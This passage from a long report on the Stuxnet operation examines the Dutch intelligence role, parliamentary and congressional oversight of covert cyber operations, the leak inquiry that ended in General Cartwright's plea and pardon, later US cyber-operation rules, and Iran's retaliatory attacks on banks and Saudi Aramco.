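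Zetter and Modderkolk's 2019 investigation connected the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, with the worm. According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), American and Israeli services asked the AIVD in 2004 to get access to Natanz. The AIVD set up two front companies with Iranian employees. The Iranians became suspicious of the first, but the second, which installed equipment, got an Iranian engineer into the plant several times. The Americans and Israelis used what he learned about the computers to adapt their code. His visits may be part of the mapping that Sanger's sources described.

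The request came about two years before Cartwright's proposal to Bush, which suggests that presidential approval in 2006 gave a new purpose to preparations already under way. It doesn't show that anyone had planned Stuxnet at the time of the request, because the CIA was already sabotaging Iran's program in other ways and would have wanted an agent at Natanz anyway.

Modderkolk's 2024 article attributed the engineer's role to a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, who worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife.

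| | 2019 account | 2024 account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Iranian engineer, unnamed | Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer |
| Cover | Front company set up by the AIVD | His own job and business trips |
| Means | Memory stick | Equipment fitted to a water pump |
| Date | About September 2007 | 2007 in most summaries, 2008 in one |
| Sources | Four intelligence sources on the AIVD's part | 43 people, 19 of them from the Dutch services |

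Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment* puts the number of sources at 43, including former employees of Israeli intelligence and the CIA. Having more sources makes the second account generally more credible, but it doesn't settle every detail.

The water pump drew the most criticism. Langner told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet" (*Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*). He is right about a bare pump, since Stuxnet 0.5 spread through infected engineering files. But in Asharq Al-Awsat's summary, Van Sabben installed contaminated equipment on the pumps, and a pump might well come with a controller and the files to program it. Michael Hayden, the CIA director at the time, spoke to de Volkskrant but would not confirm the story because the matter was still classified. One of the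 newspaper's sources said Hayden had put the cost of developing Stuxnet at $1 billion to $2 billion. The malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted that figure.

The accounts also give different dates for the sabotage. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in Dubai in January 2009. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge* dates the sabotage to 2008 and reports that he left Iran immediately afterwards and died two weeks later. Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) dates it to 2007 and places his death two years later. Perhaps he installed the equipment in 2007 and made a last, hurried trip at the end of 2008. His family recalled that he seemed to panic around the time of the attack. De Volkskrant found no sign of foul play in his death.

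An installation in 2007 fits the code better. Stuxnet 0.5 existed by November of that year, and it contained the attack that de Volkskrant described, in which valves closed at the wrong moment and gas built up. That doesn't identify who carried the code in, and the Iranian engineer and Van Sabben could both have been real agents with different tasks.

### What Dutch ministers and parliament learned

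De Volkskrant's sources said that the Dutch services knew they were helping to sabotage Iran's nuclear program but not that their agent was bringing in a new kind of cyberweapon. "The Americans used us," one source told the newspaper. It is unclear whether the agent, Van Sabben, knew what he was carrying.

English and Dutch summaries of the article differ on what the government knew. Dutch News reports that nobody told Prime Minister Jan Peter Balkenende's cabinet that a Dutchman had spread the virus. Curaçao Chronicle reports that the cabinet apparently heard nothing about the operation. The technology magazine Computable says it is unclear what Balkenende himself knew and notes that he declined to comment. The difference matters because a government could have known about the sabotage without knowing the agent's nationality.

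In Leiden University's *Government unaware of Dutch involvement in Iran nuclear weapons programme sabotage* (2024), the constitutional lawyer Wim Voermans objects that the mission could have brought the Netherlands into direct conflict with Iran, and that the government should control such missions. An unnamed AIVD executive told de Volkskrant that the service may have deliberately kept the government uninformed because of the political consequences, since it was customary to "sweep the Prime Minister's doorstep clean".

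Wouter Scherpenisse, a cybersecurity researcher, doubts that the service acted alone. In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, he argues that if the AIVD's leaders did not fully know about the operation, they could not have told ministers about it. If they did know, he thinks it highly unlikely that they had no contact with the responsible ministers, because the explanatory notes to the law treat a minister's involvement in such risky decisions as self-evident. De Volkskrant's account falls between these cases, since a service that knew it was sabotaging Iran's nuclear program had plenty to tell a minister even if it had never heard of Stuxnet. Scherpenisse also bases his argument on what the rules would lead one to expect, although the executive described a habit of avoiding them.

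Dutch ministers have never said publicly who decided on any Dutch involvement. *Vragen van het lid Karabulut* (Karabulut and Blok, 2019) is the official record of an exchange in which Sadet Karabulut, a Socialist member of parliament, asked Foreign Minister Stef Blok who had made the decision, when, and whether parliament had heard of it. Blok declined to comment on any Dutch role, citing the legal duty to protect sources. He did disclose that the AIVD had checked a book by Modderkolk for state secrets and risks to people before it was published.

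Karabulut then asked parliament to demand an independent inquiry into whether the attack was legal. According to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, Blok said in the debate that members could put such questions to its committee on the intelligence services, which meets in secret. The house rejected her motion on December 17, 2019, although two parties in the governing coalition, D66 and the ChristenUnie, voted for it.

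The 2024 article led to new questions, which the government answered much as it had before. In *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra en Palmen* (Six Dijkstra, Palmen and De Jonge, 2024), two members of parliament asked whether political leaders had known everything beforehand and approved the operation. Interior Minister Hugo de Jonge replied that the services had worked under ministerial responsibility then, as they do now. He would not say what any minister had known.

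De Jonge's answers to another member, in *Vragen van het lid Sneller* (Sneller and De Jonge, 2024), help explain how a prime minister could remain uninformed. He wrote that the ministers concerned generally decide whether to tell the prime minister what the services are doing. Sneller had cited a senior civil servant, Wim Kuijken, who thought the prime minister should know about operations like this one because of their possible geopolitical effects. De Jonge also pointed out that Dutch law does not use the word "sabotage" but allows the services to take measures that "disrupt" threats. He identified a legal basis for such measures in the 2002 act that applied at the time, but did not say whether it covered destroying centrifuges in another country.

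The *Annual report 2024* (2025) of the secret Committee for the Intelligence and Security Services records that the committee's members, the leaders of the largest parties or their replacements, requested a letter about the alleged operation and what the committee had heard. They discussed the reply with the interior and defense ministers on January 18, 2024, and then saw no reason to ask further questions. Nobody outside the committee can tell why. The ministers may have shown that de Volkskrant was wrong, or admitted a failure that the members considered too old to pursue.

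That April the committee also endorsed a strict view of its duty of confidentiality, under which members and former members may not reveal what they have or have not heard. The committee did not connect this rule with Iran, but a former member who told a reporter that nobody had mentioned Natanz would now break it. The committee did question ministers, roughly 16 years after the event, but neither voters nor Iran can learn what it found out.

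### How far the testimony can be trusted

Almost all of these sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge how much each one could have known. Hayden, the main exception, told Sanger on the record that somebody had "crossed the Rubicon" with the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction, but he declined to say what he had known about it while in office.

The sources were weakest on technical matters. The officials' story of the engineer's laptop doesn't work as they told it, they put the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges at least half a year too late, and the water pump needs a more careful description. Such mistakes are to be expected from senior people who sat through briefings but never saw the code, and they cast less doubt on what the same people said about a meeting they attended. The details Sanger left out at officials' request were probably technical too, since he told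 the journalist Paul Starobin that almost all their concerns were.

Accounts that blame a partner deserve particular caution. American officials told Sanger that Israel had caused Stuxnet's escape, and a Dutch source told Modderkolk that the Americans had used his service. Neither partner could respond without breaking secrecy. Admissions that embarrass the speaker's own side, such as the AIVD executive's remark about the prime minister's doorstep, are more believable.

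The American sources also had a political motive. Starobin asked Sanger why so many senior officials had talked to him, and Sanger said they were arguing that the president had acted decisively and rightly. Sanger agreed that this was a sophisticated form of image building, which he had also seen under Bush, but denied that it made the facts wrong. Klaidman, who interviewed many of the same kinds of people about drones, thought vanity played a part but that most wanted the public to see how hard the decisions had been. Either motive would encourage a source to dwell on Obama's careful questions and leave out anything that made him look careless.

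State Department emails are evidence that officials helped Sanger with his book. The Washington Times (2013) reported on the emails, which the nonprofit Freedom Watch had obtained through a lawsuit. In October 2011 Sanger complained to Michael Hammer, a press official at the department, that it was slow to schedule interviews. He wrote that he had already seen Thomas Donilon, the national security adviser, many times and was doing well at the Pentagon. Over the following months Hammer arranged interviews with Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and several senior aides, including the department's chief lawyer, Harold Koh. Sanger wanted to discuss, among other things, whether a legal framework for offensive cyber operations was in development.

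Senator John McCain charged that the administration had deliberately leaked secrets to make Obama look strong in an election year. The White House called this "grossly irresponsible", and Sanger said he had worked on the story from the bottom up for a year before taking it to the administration. The emails don't settle the dispute, because they show that officials wanted to help with the book but not who told Sanger about Olympic Games. Press offices also often arrange reporters' interviews with senior officials. McCain's charge covered officials who merely confirmed what Sanger already had, so it could be true even if Sanger described his work accurately. The criminal inquiry that ended in Cartwright's guilty plea suggests that the government considered some of the published material secret.

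Sanger's central claims have held up well. Zetter and Modderkolk spoke to other people, some of them Dutch and Israeli, and also concluded that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. This agreement is not fully independent, because everyone who spoke to Modderkolk could have read Sanger first. The tests on real centrifuges that Sanger described fit Langner's inference from the code that the attackers must have had centrifuges. The exact words from the Situation Room have the least support, because Sanger got them from people who remembered them months or years later, and no record of the meeting is public.

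## What official records show about oversight and the leak inquiry

No presidential document authorizing Olympic Games is public. If the operation was a covert action, US law required the president to authorize it in writing and notify certain members of Congress. Outsiders can compare these requirements with legislators' later public statements and follow the criminal inquiry that began after the Times published its account.

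### The finding and the duty to tell Congress

Before 1974, a president could plausibly deny knowing about a secret CIA operation. Congress then barred the agency from spending money on foreign operations, other than intelligence collection, unless the president had approved them in a "finding". In *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020), the law professor Robert Chesney argued that this rule gives presidents a self-interested reason to have operations checked before signing for them. Administrations did set up reviews in which the State Department and other agencies could object.

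The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (2009) contains the version of the law in force during most of Olympic Games. It required the president to determine, in a written finding, that a covert action was necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding could follow within 48 hours, but it could not approve anything that had already happened. The finding had to list every agency with a significant part in the operation and state whether any outside party, which would include a foreign intelligence service, was expected to participate. It could not authorize a violation of the Constitution or a US statute, but the text does not mention international law.

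The president then had to report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation began. In "extraordinary circumstances" he could tell only the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The 2009 text set no deadline for telling the rest of the committees. Congress later required the president to give all committee members access to the finding after 180 days or explain why not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). A president could also start an operation without first telling anyone in Congress, as long as he informed the committees "in a timely fashion" and gave his reasons for the delay.

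These were duties to inform. The statute gave no member a veto, although Congress controls the money.

Two other reporting duties seem to apply to Stuxnet. Agencies had to report significant failures, and the president had to report any significant change in an approved covert action in the same way as a new finding. The worm's escape looks like a significant failure. The 2009 switch from code that somebody had to bring into the plant to a worm that copied itself looks like a significant change, and notice of it would have given members of Congress a chance to ask how far the worm might spread. Nobody has said publicly whether they received such notice.

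### Which route Olympic Games took

The law exempted several kinds of activity, and officials could have used two of the exemptions for parts of Olympic Games.

An operation whose main purpose is to gather intelligence needs no presidential finding. That exemption would cover the beacon that first mapped the controllers at Natanz. It might even cover the registration of Stuxnet's internet addresses in November 2005, before the date participants gave for President Bush's approval. Chesney notes that the exemption no longer applies once officials decide to use the access to cause an effect. Because the program grew from mapping to sabotage in stages, officials could easily have disagreed about when that happened.

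The other exemption covers "traditional military activities", which the statute does not define. In 1991 the legislators who negotiated the law described these as activities that a US military commander directs, that relate to current or expected hostilities, and in which the overall American role is apparent or will be acknowledged. Under another reading, a new kind of operation qualifies if it resembles what armed forces have historically done.

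Olympic Games fits the 1991 description poorly. The NSA and an Israeli unit reportedly built the worm, the CIA's director helped brief the president on it, and no government meant to acknowledge it. The operation also depended on people who could enter Natanz. A Senate committee report quoted by the Congressional Research Service treated secretly recruiting foreigners with access to a target country as requiring a finding, even in support of a military operation. Although the Dutch service reportedly did the recruiting, the operation was still not a purely American military one.

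There was a case for the military label, though. General Cartwright had helped to propose the operation while he ran Strategic Command, and the Pentagon had plans for striking Iran, so a lawyer could have argued that hostilities were at least foreseeable. The Bush administration could also have argued that secret military missions needed no finding. emptywheel's *John Rizzo* (2010), a post on a national security blog, quotes the journalist Seymour Hersh describing the administration's view that the Constitution lets the president command combat forces without interference from Congress. Hersh was writing about paramilitary operations, but the post describes the same gap in cyberwarfare.

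When the attacks took place, lawyers had not settled which domestic rules applied to them. In December 2011 the legislators negotiating that year's defense bill wrote that cyber operations had too little history to show which were "traditional". *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute* (Brecher, 2012) examined which domestic rules should govern American cyberattacks outside an ordinary conflict. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney, 2012) warned that a growing number of exceptionally sensitive operations might escape the accountability rules altogether, because soldiers and spies were increasingly doing the same work.

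Hot Air's *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020), which reposts another outlet's story, mentions earlier presidential findings aimed at particular goals, "such as preventing Iran from becoming a nuclear power". If that is right, there was at least one finding on Iran's nuclear program, though it may have covered only the CIA's older sabotage with faulty parts. Still, a finding seems the more likely route because the military exemption fits so poorly. Both routes may also have been used at the same time, with one agency working under a finding and another under military orders.

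Whether an operation was run as a covert action or a military operation determined which legislators were told about it. Covert actions were reported to the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight, and military operations to the defense committees. Congress did not require regular briefings for the defense committees on offensive cyber operations until 2013. In 2011 members were still working on a bill to make the Pentagon brief them (discussed in emptywheel's *Congress to DOD*, 2011).

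### What legislators knew

Senator Dianne Feinstein chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee from 2009, so she belonged to the Gang of Eight when President Obama decided to continue the attacks. In June 2012, more than halfway through David Sanger's book, she told the San Francisco Chronicle that a reader could learn more from it than she had learned as the committee's chairman, and that this disturbed her. emptywheel's *DiFi Admits She Okayed Unleashing 21st Century WMD with Inadequate Details* quotes the interview, and KQED's *David Sanger's 'Confront and Conceal'* reports the remark.

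Feinstein's words don't establish that her briefing on Stuxnet had too little detail, as the blog concluded. She was speaking of a whole book, which also covers drones and other secret programs, and she did not say which parts were new to her. She may have known a great deal about Olympic Games or almost nothing. A reporter who reconstructs meetings will also have details, such as who lost his temper, that no official would put in a notice to Congress.

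Even the mildest reading reflects poorly on the oversight system, because the statute entitled Feinstein's committee to any information about covert actions that it requested for its work. Either the agencies had withheld information or the committee had not known what to ask for. A reader commented on the post that neither Feinstein nor her staff may have understood the technology well enough to question it. The post notes that she was not yet among the leaders when the program began under Bush, so any initial briefing went to someone else.

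The American rules on notifying Congress also covered only what US agencies did and what others did on their behalf. If Israeli programmers changed the worm on their own initiative, as one of Obama's briefers suspected, the Israelis did not have to tell Congress, and American officials could report the change only after they learned of it.

### A congressional response aimed at the leaks

In *Feinstein Statement on National Security Leaks*, issued on June 5, 2012, four days after the Times article, Senator Feinstein said she was "deeply disturbed" by leaks, most recently about "alleged cyber efforts" against Iran's nuclear program. She had sent the president a classified letter and discussed a joint hearing to investigate the leaks with Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. She also planned new legal provisions to require notice to Congress when the government deliberately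 disclosed secrets, strengthen investigations of unauthorized disclosures, and expand the government's power to prosecute leakers.

In the statement, Feinstein did not ask whether the attacks had worked, whether they were lawful or how the worm had got out. She had a serious reason for her priorities: foreign partners, she told the Chronicle, were losing trust in America's ability to keep a secret. She may also have put harder questions in the classified letter, but in public she treated the disclosure as the scandal. Other lawmakers wanted a special counsel to find the sources of the Stuxnet story and of reports about Obama's "kill list" for drone strikes, according to Talking Points Memo's *Eric Holder Assigns Two Top Prosecutors To Probe Leaks*.

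None of these statements mentions a public inquiry into the operation itself, though the intelligence committees could have investigated it in closed session. The House Committee on Homeland Security held a public hearing on Stuxnet in 2025, at which Kim Zetter testified, but that committee deals with protecting American infrastructure and does not oversee covert action.

### The inquiry that stalled

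On June 8, 2012, Attorney General Eric Holder assigned two US attorneys, Ronald Machen in Washington and Rod Rosenstein in Maryland, to direct separate FBI investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder on the Assignment of U.S. Attorneys* (2012). Both men already worked for the department, and Holder did not appoint a special counsel. Roll Call's *Holder Assigns Prosecutors to Leaks Probe* (2012) reported that they would look into disclosures about the cyberattacks on Iran, among others. In *What is the Scope of the Leak Investigations?*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2012) pointed out the next day that Holder had not said which leaks were under investigation, and there had been so many that outsiders could not be sure which ones he meant.

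Rosenstein took the Stuxnet case, and by that autumn the FBI was focusing on Cartwright, who had retired the year before. In 2013, BBC News' *Iran Stuxnet Leak Probe* cited an NBC News report that the Justice Department had told Cartwright he was a target. Little seemed to happen after that, and in March 2015 his lawyer, Gregory Craig, said he had not heard from prosecutors for more than a year.

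The Washington Post's *Leak investigation stalls amid fears of confirming U.S.-Israel operation* (2015) cited current and former officials on why the investigation of Cartwright stalled. To prove in court that he had leaked secrets, prosecutors might have to show that what he said was true and secret, which would confirm a joint attack with Israel. Israel might object, and the two governments were already quarreling over how to deal with Iran. Officials also feared that confirming the attack would disturb the nuclear talks with Iran. When prosecutors asked whether the White House would declassify material they needed, Kathryn Ruemmler, then the White House counsel, refused, citing the need to protect intelligence sources and methods.

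Craig also had leverage. According to people familiar with the case, Cartwright had White House authorization to speak with reporters. That did not by itself permit him to reveal secrets, but a trial could have exposed how the administration dealt with the press. Craig could also have demanded documents that might show other officials were the source. This kind of pressure, which lawyers call "graymail", forces the government to choose between dropping a case and revealing secrets.

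The case depended in another way on the people who ran the operation, because Obama had approved the attacks and his White House decided which evidence about them a court could see. Ruemmler's reasons may have been sound, but no judge could test them.

### Cartwright's plea and pardon

Prosecutors eventually avoided most of this trouble by charging Cartwright with making false statements to the FBI, which is a crime whether or not the underlying disclosure is one. He pleaded guilty on October 17, 2016, so there was no trial. By then the talks with Iran had also ended in an agreement.

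According to the Department of Justice's *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*, Cartwright disclosed classified information, some of it top secret, to two reporters between January and June 2012. Both reporters used it in articles, and one also used it in a book. When FBI agents interviewed him on November 2, 2012, he falsely said that he had not provided or confirmed classified information to the first reporter and was not the source of any quotation in the book. He also said he had never discussed a particular country with the second reporter, though he had confirmed classified information about that country in an email.

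The court papers did not identify the operation or the book. AP's *Former general pleads guilty in false statements probe* named the reporters as Sanger and Daniel Klaidman. The plea is therefore weak official confirmation of Olympic Games. It implies that some classified information Cartwright discussed with Sanger reached print, but Sanger's book covers several secret programs, and the papers don't show which passages came from Cartwright.

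Cartwright admitted lying and said he accepted full responsibility. He denied being the original source of the Stuxnet story, and said he had talked to the reporters about what they already knew, to protect American interests and lives. Craig described this as a familiar practice in which an official tries to persuade reporters not to publish the most harmful details. According to the plea agreement, Cartwright had "provided and confirmed" classified information to Sanger. Both accounts could be true, because an official who corrects a draft to protect one secret may well reveal another. The court did not have to decide between them, because the charge was lying to the FBI.

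If Cartwright told the truth about the order of events, someone else gave Sanger the story first. AP reported that the plea ended the inquiry, so prosecutors never publicly identified that person.

Cartwright, who had helped design the attacks, is the only person known to have been convicted in the affair. His crime was lying about conversations with journalists. He faced up to five years in prison, although the government agreed to recommend no more than six months. Obama pardoned him on January 17, 2017, three days before leaving office. The judge had not yet sentenced him, so there was no hearing at which the two sides might have argued over how much harm the disclosures had done.

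The New York Times said after the plea that such investigations frighten officials into silence and deprive the public of information it needs. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making that argument, but the public knows how presidents approved Olympic Games mainly because officials talked. The case showed other officials that the FBI might collect tens of thousands of documents to find out who talked.

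### The 2012 directive

In October 2012, four months after the Times account, Obama signed a secret order setting rules for cyberweapons, Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). One of his aides had earlier told Sanger that the administration resisted developing a grand theory of such weapons. The privacy organization EPIC (2013) requested the order under the Freedom of Information Act, but the NSA refused and the White House released only a summary. The text leaked in June 2013.

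The White House directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* required specific presidential approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, significant damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. An attack meant to break centrifuges would easily meet that test. The directive also warned that even subtle operations may have effects in places other than the target, and it told officials to make all reasonable efforts to identify the people who could be affected. The warning is general, but Stuxnet did have effects beyond its target.

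Another clause required officials to obtain consent from countries where they expected effects. A president could waive this if the need was great enough, and approved military actions were exempt. Because the clause covered only expected effects, planners who believed their worm would stay inside one plant had no reason to ask any other country. Stuxnet then spread to many other countries, and nobody would have sought consent from most of them.

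PPD-20 left covert action to be governed by its own statute. Its rule on presidential approval applied more broadly than the rest of the directive, but it exempted operations the president had already approved, which include every covert action with a proper finding. A new operation like Olympic Games, if conducted under a finding, would therefore have avoided most of the process Obama had just established.

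The directive states that it is not meant to grant new powers, apart from letting the secretary of defense act in certain emergencies. It requires the government as a whole to identify targets where cyberattacks offer a good balance of effectiveness and risk. The text therefore doesn't support EPIC's description of the directive as giving the NSA authority for cyberattacks.

The directive also shows that it replaced one from July 2004, which had a category called "sensitive offensive cyber operations". So the White House already had a written policy on such operations when Bush considered the attack on Natanz. The 2004 text would help show which procedure he was supposed to follow.

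### Changes after 2012

Congress and later presidents have since made secret military cyber operations easier to approve and have added new reports to Congress about them.

In 2013 Congress began to require quarterly briefings on offensive and other significant military cyber operations. In December 2017 it added a requirement for faster notice of the riskier ones. Under the current U.S. Code, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation. An operation is sensitive if, among other tests, it targets a country or foreign terrorist group that American forces are not openly fighting and carries at least a medium risk of side effects, retaliation or unwanted detection. An attack like Stuxnet would qualify on several of these grounds if the armed forces carried it out. Covert actions are exempt because they have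 their own notice rules.

The larger change came in August 2018, when Congress declared that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity and so needs no finding. "Clandestine" normally means only that an operation is secret, but the law defines it to include operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge. The legislators who negotiated the bill complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating the question. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (2021) now lists clandestine operations among those the secretary of defense prepares and, when authorized, conducts.

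| | Covert action | Secret military cyber operation since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | President | President or secretary of defense |
| Required form | Written finding | None specified |
| Who in Congress hears | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | Armed services and appropriations committees |
| When they hear | Normally before it begins | Within 48 hours afterwards if "sensitive", otherwise in quarterly briefings |

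Chesney generally approves of the new system but concedes that if the secretary can approve an operation, the president's self-interest no longer guarantees a wide review that includes people outside the military. The law lists circumstances in which an operation qualifies, but one of them is that the president or the secretary directed it, so the list may not exclude anything.

President Trump also rescinded PPD-20 that month, as CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* reported. Its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, is classified. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, says the replacement focused on delegating authority to the secretary so that Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, could act quickly. Congress responded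 in December 2019 by requiring the secretary to report any such delegation within 15 days, along with the operations planned under it.

The CIA's rules reportedly loosened too. According to the story that Hot Air reposted, Trump signed a broad finding that let the agency approve its own covert cyber operations without going to the White House each time. Earlier findings had dealt with one goal, such as stopping an Iranian bomb, whereas this one covered a method. A president's signature was supposed to make the president answerable for a particular operation, but if the report is accurate, it now covers operations the president may never have considered.

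Congress also does not have to vote before an attack of this kind. By Chesney's account, government lawyers treat a military operation as "war" in the constitutional sense only if it is large and long, and usually only if it exposes American troops to serious danger. They read the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits unapproved hostilities to 60 days, in much the same way. A worm puts no soldiers at risk, so under this reading the limit does not apply. Chesney considers this reasoning dated, because a cyberattack can cause a dangerous escalation without any troops nearby. He also finds no American statute or order that specifically forbids planting malware in industrial control systems, since the domestic rules mostly cover who approves an operation and who is told about it.

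The government is more open about such operations in 2026 than it was about Olympic Games, on which it stayed silent, although officials still choose which operations to acknowledge. Nextgov/FCW's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026) reported in May that Trump's new strategy names offensive cyber operations as one possible response to terrorism. Officials had already publicly acknowledged some cyber operations tied to military activity.

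The rules are still changing. Before the administration published its cyber strategy, PYMNTS reported that the administration planned to review the 2018 memorandum and might revise it. The defense act for fiscal 2026 restricts changes to the powers of Cyber Command's commander unless certain conditions are met, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the act's other cyber provisions, which include budget procedures and reporting lines within the Pentagon.

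In August 2026 Trump also brought private companies into cyber operations. Under the program described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), firms can propose operations against international criminal groups and help conduct them under government control. The government must approve each operation in writing, according to the Wiley analysis. Chertoff's *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026) finds that the program raises new questions for the companies. The program is for fighting crime and gives no authority to sabotage another government's technology, but it adds people who may carry out an attack they did not decide on.

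### Whether secret oversight was enough

Defenders of the system can say that Olympic Games was under more democratic control than its secrecy suggests. Two elected presidents approved it, and the second, who ordered the attacks sped up, reportedly kept asking whether they could harm civilians. The law probably required notice to at least eight legislators from both parties. A public debate would have led Iran to shut the attackers out, so the public could not have consented beforehand. Chesney adds that officials take more care when they know someone outside their own circle will learn what they did. He thinks Congress has handled cyber operations better than conventional war, though he admits that finding out how well the reporting rules work would take extensive interviews.

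Applying this to Olympic Games requires assuming every step after the presidents' approval. Nobody has published the finding, the date of any notice or the names of those who received it. Feinstein's remark is the best public evidence of what an overseer knew, but it is ambiguous. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers described the older briefings, given only to a few committee leaders, as oral and "often cursory". If the briefings on Olympic Games were like that, legislators had little information for overseeing the operation.

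Legislators also depended on the agencies they oversaw for information. Obama was reportedly told in 2010 that the worm was still causing damage. If legislators were told the same, the inspectors' reports would have given them reason to doubt it, but only if someone on their small staff knew to check those reports. A member with doubts could not have raised them publicly.

Secrecy about Stuxnet is harder to defend years after the attack than before it, because by the end of 2010 Iran knew about the worm and anyone could study the code. The government still had sources, methods and an ally to protect. These are good reasons to withhold some facts, but they don't obviously justify withholding all of them, including whether the president signed a finding and whether Congress heard that the worm had escaped. The government has disclosed a similar operation when it wanted to. The Washington Post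 noted that, to convict a CIA officer of espionage, the government revealed sensitive details of an earlier plan to sabotage Iran's nuclear program and even let a Russian scientist who had taken part testify.

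## How Iran and other states responded, and what international law says

Iran acknowledged that someone had attacked its centrifuges but made no legal complaint. In late 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told reporters that software installed in electronic parts had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges" (quoted in D'Ascanio). Salehi, who ran Iran's nuclear agency, blamed "Westerners". Neither man confirmed that the software was Stuxnet.

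Colonel Gary Brown, an American military lawyer, called this a "non-position" in an October 2011 article that Carpenter and Grufman quote. He wrote that specialists finally had a well-documented cyberattack to discuss, but Iran had passed up its chance to protest. A formal protest would have invited questions about the damage and how the worm had got in. An article on the Good Morning America website suggested that Iran may also have stayed silent because a government that never acknowledges an attack faces no pressure at home to retaliate. The article warned that Americans should expect retaliation now that Ahmadinejad had been forced to admit the attack, either through computers or through more roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

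### The attacks on American banks

Around December 2011, attackers began launching distributed denial-of-service attacks on the websites of American banks. They had infected thousands of computers and ordered them to send requests to the same servers, which then could not respond to real customers.

In March 2016 U.S. prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for two computer companies, ITSecTeam and Mersad, over cyberattacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards sponsored both firms. Prosecutors also alleged that the attacks hit 46 companies on more than 176 days, locked hundreds of thousands of customers out of their accounts and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars, but did not expose customers' data. Iran's Foreign Ministry objected that Washington had provided no documentary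 evidence, as The Iran Primer's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks* reports.

One of the seven, Hamid Firoozi, also allegedly entered the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York, in August and September 2013. He could read the water level. He could normally have operated the gate too, but workers had disconnected it for maintenance. Of the targets in the charges, the dam's control system is the most similar to Stuxnet's. But prosecutors accused him of obtaining information, not of trying to open the gate.

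The best evidence of the motive for the bank attacks is the NSA's *Iran* (2015), a memo dated April 12, 2013, that the agency prepared for a meeting with its British counterpart. Edward Snowden gave the memo to reporters, and The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) made it public. The NSA wrote that intercepted communications indicated that the attacks were retaliation for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials were aware of them.

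This is much stronger evidence than timing alone, but the memo never mentions Stuxnet. "Western activities" could also include other sabotage, the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists or the sanctions on Iran's program. Banks would be an obvious target in retaliation for financial sanctions. Officials who knew about the attacks also may not have ordered them.

American politicians offered a different explanation, that the leak would provoke Iran. After The New York Times described Olympic Games in June 2012, Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, told a Senate committee that publishing such a story was "almost taunting the Iranians to respond". Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, warned that other countries and terrorists might now feel justified in attacking. Zenko quoted both men in *National Security Leaks and Iranian Revenge* but rejected the idea, writing that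 Iran was surely exploring such attacks already and would not base its decision on a newspaper headline.

The order of events mostly supports him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | VirusBlokAda finds Stuxnet |
| Late 2010 | Ahmadinejad acknowledges an attack on the centrifuges |
| December 2011 | The attacks on American banks begin, according to prosecutors |
| April 2012 | Malware hits Iran's oil industry |
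| June 1, 2012 | The Times describes Olympic Games |
| August 15, 2012 | Malware erases data at Saudi Aramco |
| September 2012 | The bank attacks become almost weekly |
| May 2013 | The bank attacks end |

The bank attacks began about six months before the Times published its account, so the article cannot have caused them. It could have contributed to the escalation that September, but so could the attack on Iran's oil industry in April. Sources disagree about when the bank attacks began. The NSA put the start in August 2012, and a timeline by Anderson and Sadjadpour of the Carnegie Endowment puts the first attack in September. Both may have counted from when the campaign intensified. Relying only on those later dates would make it much easier to blame the leak.

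### Saudi Aramco and what Iran learned

The most destructive attack attributed to Iran in this period hit Saudi Arabia, which has not been accused of building Stuxnet. Malware called Shamoon erased data from computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Aramco said that the attack affected about 30,000 computers and that oil production had continued, according to SecurityWeek's *Saudi Oil Giant Aramco Says Things Are Fine After Cyber Attack*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* puts the number at about 35,000 and notes that a Qatari gas company also went offline less than two weeks later.

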